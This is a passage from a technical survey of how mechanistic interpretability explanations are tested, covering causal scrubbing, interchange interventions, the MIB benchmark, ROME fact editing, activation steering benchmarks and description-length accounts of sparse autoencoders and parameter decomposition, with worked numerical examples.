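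Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's post that he had been wrong to think he knew what the scores meant. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but with the lower scores he could not tell whether an explanation was good enough to be useful or too incomplete to be worth anything. He wanted to judge explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. In a later review he still thought the measure was the most reasonable one available, but he said its main result had been to persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model.

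### False hypotheses that pass

A false hypothesis can pass the test perfectly if its errors cancel. Chan and colleagues give the example of an induction head that adds 10 to the score for the right token, while another head subtracts 3 and the rest of the model adds 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head gives the right total, 10, even though it leaves out the other head and the rest of the model. They do not expect such exact cancellation often, especially on data like the training data, because training is unlikely to preserve a part that only hurts performance there.

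Shuffling is more likely to miss a false hypothesis when the network is inaccurate, because it can correct some errors while making others worse. Suppose a network should add four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but its total is always 2 too high. Someone wrongly proposes that it ignores the last number. Swapping that number at random changes nothing half the time. A quarter of the time it replaces 1 with −1, which lowers the total by 2 and corrects the error. In the remaining quarter it replaces −1 with 1, and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing the errors input by input would show that the hypothesis is false.

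Shuffling can also improve a model's performance by weakening signals that mislead it. In the bracket checker, a more detailed hypothesis about the nesting head scored 84%, compared with 77% for the less detailed version. The extra detail let the algorithm build each activation from several different strings, which weakened some of the misleading signals. Chan and colleagues concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

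In the most extreme example, the hypothesis contains information that the model lacks. The model has to guess a bit it cannot compute. In easy rounds it gets 2 points for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it guesses. In hard rounds it would get 10 or lose 20, so it answers "I don't know" and gets 0. Its average score is 0.25 points. Suppose someone claims that the model gives the correct answer in every hard round. The algorithm then treats a hard round as interchangeable with any easy round in which the model's guess matches that correct answer. Half the swaps in hard rounds therefore turn "I don't know" into a correct answer worth 10 points, and the average rises to about 2.6. A researcher acting in good faith would never propose this hypothesis, but an automated search for high-scoring explanations might find something like it.

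Some false hypotheses pass because causal scrubbing uses a hypothesis only to decide which activations are interchangeable. In the six-weight network, "h₁ is the amount by which a exceeds b" and "h₁ is ten times that amount" allow the same swaps, so they get the same score. The vague claim that part of a network sorts a list also passes whichever sorting method the network uses, and someone with one method in mind may take the score as support for it. The score tests a particular method only if the hypothesis spells out that method's intermediate steps. The rules also let researchers rewrite the network as any program with the same outputs, including a lookup table, as the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges.

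Redwood's researchers therefore use the method to reject hypotheses, not to certify them. A hypothesis implies that the swaps will not change the average loss, so a large change counts against it. If the loss stays the same, the hypothesis has passed one demanding test, but further evidence may still overturn it. The researchers suspect that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. As a partial remedy, they suggest letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis. If an addition changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. They have not solved the case in which the proposer and the opponent divide the network into incompatible parts.

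### Swaps that should change the answer

The swaps in causal scrubbing should leave performance unchanged, but those in a related test, the interchange intervention, should change the output in a particular way. Researchers take a simple algorithm proposed as a description of the network and give one of its variables the value it would have had on a different input. They then make the matching change in the network and compare the outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory of when such an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network.

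Suppose a network adds numbers, and researchers think one of its activations holds the carry from the ones column. For 12 + 9, the carry is 1 and the answer is 21. If the carry were changed to 0, the answer would be 11. The carry for 12 + 3 is 0, so the researchers run the network on 12 + 9, replace the activation with its value from 12 + 3, and check whether the network answers 11. This is a strong test because 11 is not the right answer to either problem, so the network could not produce it by copying one of the two answers.

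The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps after which the algorithm and the network agree. It also needs a baseline, because an irrelevant activation would score about 50% in a network that adds correctly. With random digits, two sums have the same carry about half the time, and swapping the carry then leaves the algorithm's answer unchanged, so it still matches the network's. Testing only pairs with different carries would remove these automatic matches.

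A variable may also be spread over many units that hold other information. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to this case by re-expressing the activations in terms of new directions, then swapping values along only some of them. Their framework also covers causal scrubbing, ablation and sparse autoencoders. Researchers still have to propose an algorithm and decide where in the network to look for its variables. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers may miss a real structure if they test the wrong matches between the algorithm and the network.

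### A benchmark for circuits and variables

Researchers used to test the many methods for finding circuits and variables on different tasks with different scores. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare them on the same tasks and scores. The tasks are arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, school science questions, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. The main models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

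The first track is for methods that find circuits. Mueller and colleagues replace the activations outside the proposed circuit with those from an altered prompt, such as one with different names, and measure how strongly the model still prefers the original prompt's answer to the altered one's. They convert this into a faithfulness score, which is 0 if the circuit does no better than replacing all the activations and 1 if it matches the full model. They repeat this for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, so a method can't win just by proposing a large circuit.

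Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out parts that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two totals across circuit sizes. The first adds up faithfulness itself, so a circuit scoring 1.2 beats one scoring 1. This total suits a search for the parts that help with a task. The second adds up the distance from 1, so a score of 1.2 counts as an error of 0.2. It suits an attempt to explain everything the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, which lets them check directly whether a method finds the right connections.

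The second track uses interchange interventions to test methods that locate a variable, such as the carry. A method has to find the place in the network, and the directions there, where a swap has the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm.

In the results published in April 2025, the best methods for finding circuits were attribution, which estimates how much each connection matters, and mask optimisation, which learns which connections to keep. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions from examples of the swaps it should reproduce, did best at finding variables. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single units. Distributed alignment search has an advantage over sparse autoencoders because it trains on the task and they do not, but single units have no such advantage.

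A method can win the circuit track without explaining what the circuit computes, because its entry is only a list of connections. The variable track does test such an explanation, but people have to write it as an algorithm first.

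## Changing behaviour on purpose

Anyone who knows which part of a network does what should be able to change one behaviour without changing the others. In the six-weight network, the second unit handles the pairs in which b is larger. Someone who knows this can triple the weight from that unit to the output and predict the result. Of the 100 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9, the network will give three times the correct distance for the 45 in which b is larger and the correct distance for the other 55.

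Researchers deliberately change a language model's behaviour in two main ways. One is to edit the weights, usually to replace a stored fact. The other is steering, which means adding something to the activations while the model generates text, without changing the weights.

### Replacing a stored fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They argued that inserting a new fact that holds in different contexts, without changing facts about other subjects, "would demonstrate fine-grained understanding" of how the model stores facts.

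Meng and colleagues based their explanation on an earlier experiment. They added noise to the name of a subject, such as the Space Needle, so that the model often failed to output its location. Then they restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought back the answer. The middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name mattered most. They proposed that the last matrix in such an MLP, W, works as a lookup table. It receives a key k, which is a list of activations that identifies the subject, and turns it into a value v, which is a list that holds facts about the subject.

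To change a fact, ROME first averages the key over many short texts that end in the subject's name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model give the new answer without changing much else about the subject. Finally, it calculates the change to W that produces this value with the least disturbance to other keys:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C records how strongly ordinary text activates each part of the key. For example, suppose that keys have two numbers, values have one, and W = (2, 5). The key (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2, and we want 10.2. Without C, the formula adds (3, 4) to W, which gives 10.2 but also changes the value for the key (1, 0) from 2 to 5. If ordinary text activates the first number far more than the second, C puts nearly all of the change in the second weight. The formula then adds about (0, 6.25), which still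 gives 10.2 and leaves the value for (1, 0) at about 2.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as that Pierre Curie, a physicist, worked in medicine. They used three main scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one. Generalisation is the same share for reworded prompts. Specificity uses similar subjects for which the old answer is correct, such as other physicists, and is the share of prompts on which the model still prefers it. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

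| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning, or further training, made the change as reliably as ROME did, so high efficacy is almost no evidence of understanding. The other two scores are more informative. ROME's specificity of 75.4% is only 2.7 points below the unedited model's, while each kind of fine-tuning did badly on either rewording or similar subjects. The lookup-table account therefore seems to have helped, but ROME's success also depended partly on gradient descent, which found the value without anyone needing to understand the numbers in it.

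Later tests measured whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that methods like ROME average less than 50% on such tests. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still uses the original three scores, along with tests of two-step questions and of other names for the subject. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports that researchers agree edits generalise very poorly, but attributes much of this to how the field sets up and evaluates editing.

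A poor score on implied facts does not necessarily mean that the explanation behind an edit is wrong. Meng and colleagues found that the model stores "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. If it also stores the Eiffel Tower's city and country separately, an accurate edit to the city would not change the country. These tests measure whether the edited model is consistent, which is what a user wants. To test an explanation, researchers would have to say beforehand which related answers should change.

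### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering changes the activations h in one layer to

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction and α is the strength of the change. A simple way to find v is to take the average activations on text that contains a concept and subtract the average on text that does not. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v = (2, 0). A sparse autoencoder offers a ready-made alternative, because each entry in its dictionary is a direction that already has a description. If a feature's description is "baseball" and the model uses that feature to write about baseball, adding its direction should bring baseball into the model's answers.

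In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning. They took 500 descriptions of sparse autoencoder features for each of two layers in Google's open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each description, they had a language model write 144 training examples, half of them containing the described concept. They gave the Gemma models ordinary instructions while steering them towards the concept. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one using half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

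Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that answers a request for a recipe by writing only about baseball therefore scores zero.

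Wu and colleagues also measured how well most of the methods detect the concept in text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes a small change to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | – |
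| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe (trained only to detect) | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Sparse autoencoders did worse than subtracting two averages, and prompting did better than every other method. The table also shows that a direction can track a concept almost perfectly even if adding it does little to make the model write about that concept. Choosing features with labelled examples raised the autoencoder's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering.

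For every steering method, increasing the steering strength α made the model worse at following instructions. Wu and colleagues also point out that the automatically written descriptions tend to be about particular tokens and miss broader ideas, so some of the autoencoders' failures may be due to the descriptions.

### Choosing better features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that the benchmark had used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to something in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes next. One feature in Gemma-2-2B was strongly active on the word "primary". Steering with it had no effect at medium strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Another feature got an input score of zero, but steering with it made the model write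 sensibly about hair.

Arad and colleagues looked for output features by amplifying each feature once while the model read a neutral phrase and checking whether the words the feature should promote became more probable. Keeping only the features that passed this check raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that is roughly the improvement over the AxBench paper's scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Part of that gain came from rerunning the benchmark, perhaps because they used different instructions. Prompting scored about 1.07 in both cases.

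The check is itself a small intervention, so Arad and colleagues were partly choosing features that steer well by trying to steer with them. This is sensible if the goal is control, but it means the later success does little to confirm the original descriptions.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) improved the descriptions instead. It used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. It matched features to tags by how often each feature was active in posts with that tag, and kept the 50 best matches on each site. On several sites, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA. Leaving out a filter based on the features' effects made only a modest difference, so a good description of when a feature is active can sometimes predict what adding it will do. But the results cover only the features with the clearest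 matches, and prompting also did better with the simpler labels.

Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and note that prompting is hard to match because developers train models to follow prompts. An explanation can therefore be right even if steering with it scores below prompting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports experiments in which the features whose activity best matched a behaviour were not the best ones for producing it.

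By 2026, trained methods had largely closed the gap. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. It beat both prompting and LoRA on AxBench's tests for layer 20 of the two Gemma models, although the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained component called a shift adapter scored 0.867 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.914 for LoRA. Both scores come from a modified version of the benchmark, so they are not comparable with those in the table. Training found the changes in both papers, so the gains did not require a better explanation of the model.

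### Waking an unused path

A change can also succeed for a reason that has nothing to do with how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. The following version has a direct connection from input to output and a layer with two activations:

h₁ = x,  h₂ = 0,  output = x + 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂

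The layer contributes nothing. The first activation varies with the input, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. The second has a large output weight but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Suppose researchers suspect that the network stores x along the diagonal direction, which they measure as h₁ + h₂. They run the network on x = 1, which gives activations (1, 0), and replace the diagonal part with its value from x = 5, where the activations are (5, 0). This changes h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 and leaves h₁ − h₂, which measures the other diagonal, at 1. The new activations are therefore (3, 2), and the output is 1 + 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 5.

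The network now behaves exactly as if its input were 5, but only because the change used the variation in the disconnected activation to switch on the dormant one. The researchers may therefore not have found where the network stores x, even though they seem to have. Replacing h₁ alone, h₂ alone or both with their values from x = 5 leaves the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small when it completed sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. The model has to track which name came first, and earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 plays almost no part in this. The researchers nevertheless trained a direction in that MLP's activations to carry the information. Swapping activations along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, or 13.5% after they removed the disconnected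 part of the direction. Swapping the whole MLP's activations made the model slightly more confident in the right answer.

The method can also find real variables, since a direction they trained in the residual stream passed the same checks. Swapping along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, which means the model usually switched to the wrong name. After they removed the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads cannot read, the reduction was still 127.5%.

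MLPs can contain many misleading directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also showed that ROME's edits closely resemble this kind of change, which may explain why an edit can work in a layer that does not seem to store the fact.

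Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They regard these directions as ordinary facts about how networks represent information, and they argue that the check for disconnected parts can reject good explanations. In Makelov and colleagues' version of the small network, a third activation carries x to the output, so it is plainly the right place to intervene. But part of its direction is disconnected in the technical sense, because changes to the second and third activations can cancel out. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing this part leaves only 20% of the effect, so changing x from 1 to 5 moves the output to 1.8 instead of 5.

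That figure depends on whether the remaining part of the direction is rescaled to length 1. If it is, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiments, the output reaches 5. The same happens with the misleading direction, because with only one output, the connected part of either direction is the same once rescaled. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this small example, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the check, though for a different reason from the one they give.

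Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from real models. Swapping along the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as finding nothing. A reduction of about 50% in the model's preference can be trivial, because if the right name has a probability of 0.505, a drop to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a job, so one that consistently shifts the preference this far is still important. Another experiment, on facts, trained each direction on a single pair, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may have learned only to produce the other answer.

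The disagreement is partly about what counts as the network's own mechanism. Describing the small network's three activations in terms of different directions can make the misleading direction look like the one the network really uses. Makelov and colleagues accept this, but they argue that attention heads and MLPs have different functions in real models, so researchers should not mix them freely.

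*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range, where they could switch on unused paths. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden paths to four language models. The paths were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not affect normal behaviour. Liu and Chen then trained directions to change whether a model wrote "he" or "she". When the hidden paths pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81–100% of the successful changes relied mostly on those paths.

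In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful changes depended on units behaving abnormally. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen kept the search from using the direction that normally carries the information. Their check can miss cases where every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal, so the true rates could be higher. The evidence so far suggests that trained interventions readily exploit unused paths where they exist, but ordinary models may have few that are easy to detect.

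### Success without an explanation

People can change a model's behaviour by prompting or fine-tuning it without knowing how it works. For example, someone who knows nothing about activations can ask for a poem about baseball and get one. Producing the intended change is therefore not sufficient evidence of understanding. It supports an explanation only if the explanation predicted something that trial and error would not have supplied, such as how large the change would be and what else would change.

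Changing a behaviour on purpose is a demanding test because steering one behaviour can also change others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as conciseness and initiative, and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average. A typical significant side effect was 0.20–0.25 points on a four-point scale, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

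The similarity between two behaviours' directions accounted for at most 23% of the variation in these effects. Similarity could not have explained the effects very well, because it is symmetric and they often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

One simple pattern did much better, with about 64% of the variation lying along a single scale from terse answers to elaborate ones with more explanation and initiative. Someone who had proposed it in advance could have predicted many of the side effects without knowing anything about the individual directions.

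Ong and colleagues also forecast side effects before steering. From ordinary text, they learned how changes in one layer affect a later one and how to detect each behaviour there. For the side effects they flagged as large, they correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68–78% of the time. They could rank behaviours by how much each would change, but could not predict the exact amounts. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used only the weights of a sparse autoencoder to predict how strongly they would have to steer with each feature. The rank correlation between their predictions and the strengths needed reached about 0.55 in absolute value, but the predictions worked less well in later layers.

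These forecasts are statistical and can be made without understanding the model, so they are a better baseline than prompting. An explanation of a steering direction should predict the direction's side effects more accurately than a formula fitted to the model's activations.

Interventions can still reveal things that passive prediction cannot. AxBench's linear probe would do very well at detecting whether a concept is present, but only steering shows how little the probe's direction does to produce that concept. An intervention can also distinguish two networks that agree on every input, such as the six-weight network and the single-unit version from the first section. Tripling the single unit's output weight changes the formula to (a − b) + 6 × ReLU(b − a), which gives five times the distance when b is larger, whereas tripling the output weight of the corresponding unit in the six-weight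 network gives three times the distance.

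## Counting the bits an explanation needs

A lookup table can predict a network's behaviour perfectly, and a copy of the weights can do everything the network does. Neither involves any understanding, but both would do badly on a test that also counted the length of an explanation. The standard way to count it is the two-part code. Someone who wants to send data to a friend first sends an explanation of the data, then the corrections the friend needs to recover the data exactly:

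total length = bits to state the explanation + bits to correct its errors

The principle of minimum description length is to choose the explanation with the smallest total. (A related method, surprise accounting, counts coincidences in bits.)

For example, the data might be the six-weight network's outputs for the 100 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9. Each output is one of ten digits, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits to send. If each character of a formula takes 8 bits, the totals are:

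| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some digit from 0 to 9" | about 0 | 332 | 332 |
| a − b | 24 | 149 | 173 |
| Distance between a and b | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| List of all 100 answers | 332 | 0 | 332 |

The formula for the distance is |a − b|, which has five characters. With a − b, the friend replaces each negative result with the next answer from a list of 45 corrections. The vague explanation takes as many bits in total as the full list of answers, because it leaves every bit to the corrections, while the full list puts every bit in the explanation. A copy of a network's weights has the same fault as the full list, since it needs no corrections but is exactly as long as the network it is supposed to explain. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, a copy at 8 bits per weight takes 12 billion bits.

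### The price of a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few dictionary entries, look very good by this measure. Suppose a model keeps 768 numbers for each token. At 8 bits each, they take 6,144 bits. An autoencoder with 16,384 entries might use 32 of them for a given token. There are about 2³³⁰ ways to choose 32 entries from 16,384, so it takes about 330 bits to say which are active. Recording how strongly each one is active takes another 32 × 8 = 256 bits. The total is about 586 bits, less than a tenth of the original.

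This leaves out the dictionary, which the friend also needs. It contains 16,384 × 768 numbers, which take up about 101 million bits. Each token saves 5,558 bits, so the savings match the size of the dictionary after about 18,000 tokens. Spread over 100 million tokens, the dictionary adds only one bit per token.

The dictionary should be counted even when it adds few bits per vector. Otherwise, the lookup table that Gao and colleagues described, which has an entry for every activation vector, would appear to beat the autoencoder. For a million vectors, naming an entry takes only 20 bits, compared with the autoencoder's 586. With the dictionary included, the lookup table needs 6,144 + 20 = 6,164 bits per vector, slightly more than sending the vectors as they are.

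The 586 bits also leave out the corrections for the autoencoder's errors. Suppose the autoencoder explains 90% of the variance. If the errors are spread evenly over the 768 numbers, sending them at the original precision takes only ½ log₂ 10 ≈ 1.7 fewer bits per number than sending the original numbers. The corrections then take about 4,870 bits, and the total is about 5,450, only 11% less than the original. Most of the apparent saving therefore comes from leaving out the errors. That would be reasonable if the model ignored them, but some must matter, because GPT-4 predicted text much worse with an autoencoder spliced in.

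### Choosing the size of the dictionary

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use code length to choose between autoencoders. They first decide how much error to tolerate. Then they train autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features, keep those that meet the tolerance, and round the activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows. They calculate how many bits it takes on average to send each autoencoder's activations, and pick the autoencoder that needs the fewest. They don't count the bits for the corrections, since all the candidates are about equally accurate, or for the dictionary, since it takes the same number of bits however much data is sent.

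They tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With small dictionaries, the features looked like dots or small fragments of digits. Many were active at once, and most of the bits recorded how active each one was. With very large dictionaries, the features looked like whole digits copied from the data. Few were active, but identifying each one took more bits. The shortest code came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Most people would probably choose the strokes too. But this is one small dataset, and the only evidence that the strokes are the right parts is how they look.

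For language models, Ayonrinde and colleagues only compare some illustrative numbers. They use a simpler formula that gives an upper limit:

bits = active features × (bits per size + log₂ of the dictionary size)

An existing autoencoder for GPT-2, with 25,000 dictionary entries, 65 active features and 7 bits for the size of each active feature, needs about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activations. At the other extreme is a hypothetical dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. The published figure for this dictionary is 13,993 bits, but that comes from multiplying two terms that should be added under the published formula. Adding them gives about 2,006.

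The autoencoder still needs fewer bits, but only because the imaginary dictionary covers every possible text. If the dictionary instead had an entry for each of a billion activations in a real dataset, naming one would take only about 30 bits. A method that doesn't count the bits needed to store the dictionary would therefore rank the lookup table above the autoencoder, at least on data the table already contains. The MNIST experiment avoids this problem by measuring errors on images that the autoencoders did not train on.

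Larger dictionaries also tend to split features. A feature for the letter P, for example, may become dozens of features for P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues study the simplest case, in which a text may or may not have each of two properties, such as being in French and being about cooking. A dictionary can have one entry for each property, or three entries for "only French", "only cooking" and "both". If each property occurs in 10% of texts, the averages per text are:

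| Texts with both properties | Active features, two entries | Active features, three entries | Bits, two entries | Bits, three entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (closely related) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Splitting always reduces the number of active features, so a training penalty on active features encourages it. But splitting shortens the code only if the combination is common enough to justify its own entry.

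This result depends on coding each feature separately. Coding all the features together would take the same number of bits for both dictionaries, because they carry the same information. Ayonrinde and colleagues code features separately because they think people can only understand features one at a time. Their advice about splitting therefore comes partly from a readability requirement that they add to description length.

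### Taking the weights apart

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) applied the same principle to a network's weights instead of its activations. They note that a unit-by-unit account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long. Their alternative, parameter decomposition, splits the weights into parts that add up to the original weights. It aims to use as few parts as possible for each input and to make each part as simple as possible.

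They measure simplicity by rank. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r of these. The cost of describing what the network uses on one input is:

bits = sum over the parts in use of (log₂ C + α × rank)

Here C is the number of parts, so naming one takes log₂ C bits, and α is the number of bits allowed for each unit of rank.

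Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose correct parts they knew in advance. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The method found a part for each input, pointing in almost exactly the right direction (a cosine similarity of 0.998) but about 11% too small. Standard matrix factorisation methods could have found at most two parts. Another network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 units, so units have to contribute to more than one function. The method found a part for each function, though some parts also computed a little of another function. When they spread the units over two layers, more of the parts computed two functions.

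The method needed a lot of computation and tuning, so it was practical only for toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a more scalable version, which trains a second network to predict how far each part can be removed on a given input. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports that when this version had 20 parts available for a toy network with five directions, it used five and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing.

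In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They left out the weights that convert tokens to and from activations and split the other 28 million into rank-one parts. The method allowed up to 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000, and the average token needed 205 of them.

Some of these parts have clear functions. One pair makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens, a behaviour researchers usually credit to a single head. Two others help the model close angle brackets. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and deleting these two parts reduces it to 0.046. Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote one part by hand so that the model would complete text emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same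 with fewer side effects, and they admit that they picked an easy case.

### One part for every input

Parameter decomposition is open to the same kind of cheating as a dictionary. Suppose a network has a single weight, 3, and there are four data points. Someone gives each data point its own part with a weight of 3, then adds a fifth part of −9 so that the total is still 3. Each data point needs only one part, but the decomposition is just a lookup table, and the same trick works for any network.

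To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues require that removing the unused parts in any combination, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged. The lookup table fails because keeping one unused part raises the weight from 3 to 6. Nobody can check every combination in a language model, so the researchers try random ones and search for the most damaging ones.

The requirement seems to reduce splitting. Given between half and four times as much room, the method still used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts, not counting the rarest ones. The number of features in transcoders, by contrast, grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

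The language model's parts do not fully meet the requirement. A 20-step search for damaging combinations changed the model's predictions by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure of difference, and a 320-step search changed them by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues want to improve these results, but they argue that a perfect score is too strict a requirement. Each unused part adds a little noise, which normally cancels out. A search can keep only the parts whose noise is positive, so the total becomes large even if the decomposition is good.

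Even so, an explanation can look much shorter without the requirement. Fourteen parts are enough to predict the ">" after "< u , v" if all the others are deleted, but they fail completely when the search chooses which of the others to keep. For the shorter prompt "< u", an explanation built to withstand the search needed 162 parts.

The decomposition shortens the list of things a person has to look at to follow one input, but it is less clear that it shortens the description of the whole network. Saying which 205 of about 10,000 parts a token needs takes roughly 1,440 bits. But each part consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix it comes from, so describing all the parts takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million for the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues leave out the bits needed to describe the parts when they count bits to decide which parts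 to group together, because those bits become negligible over enough data.

Some rule also has to determine which parts are on that list. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) defines a part by the direction it reads, the direction it writes and the rule that determines when it matters, which makes the rule part of the explanation. In Bushnaq and colleagues' work, the rule is a separate transformer. From the dimensions they give, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Someone who wants to know which parts a new input will use needs the rule, unless they are given the list.

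Yan (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, reports that a related method can replace all of a model's attention and MLP matrices after the values in the replacements are trained further. This training makes the replacements work better but weakens the evidence that they describe the original weights.

### Shorter but no clearer

A description's length depends on the language it is in. The formula |a − b| takes 40 bits, but in many programming languages it is written abs(a-b), which takes 64. A copy of the six weights at 8 bits each takes 48, so the formula is shorter than the copy only in the first notation.

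The usual reply is a theorem that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. A difference of a few thousand bits doesn't matter when comparing an explanation with a copy of a billion weights. But it can change which of two explanations of similar length is shorter, and that comparison is more common in practice.

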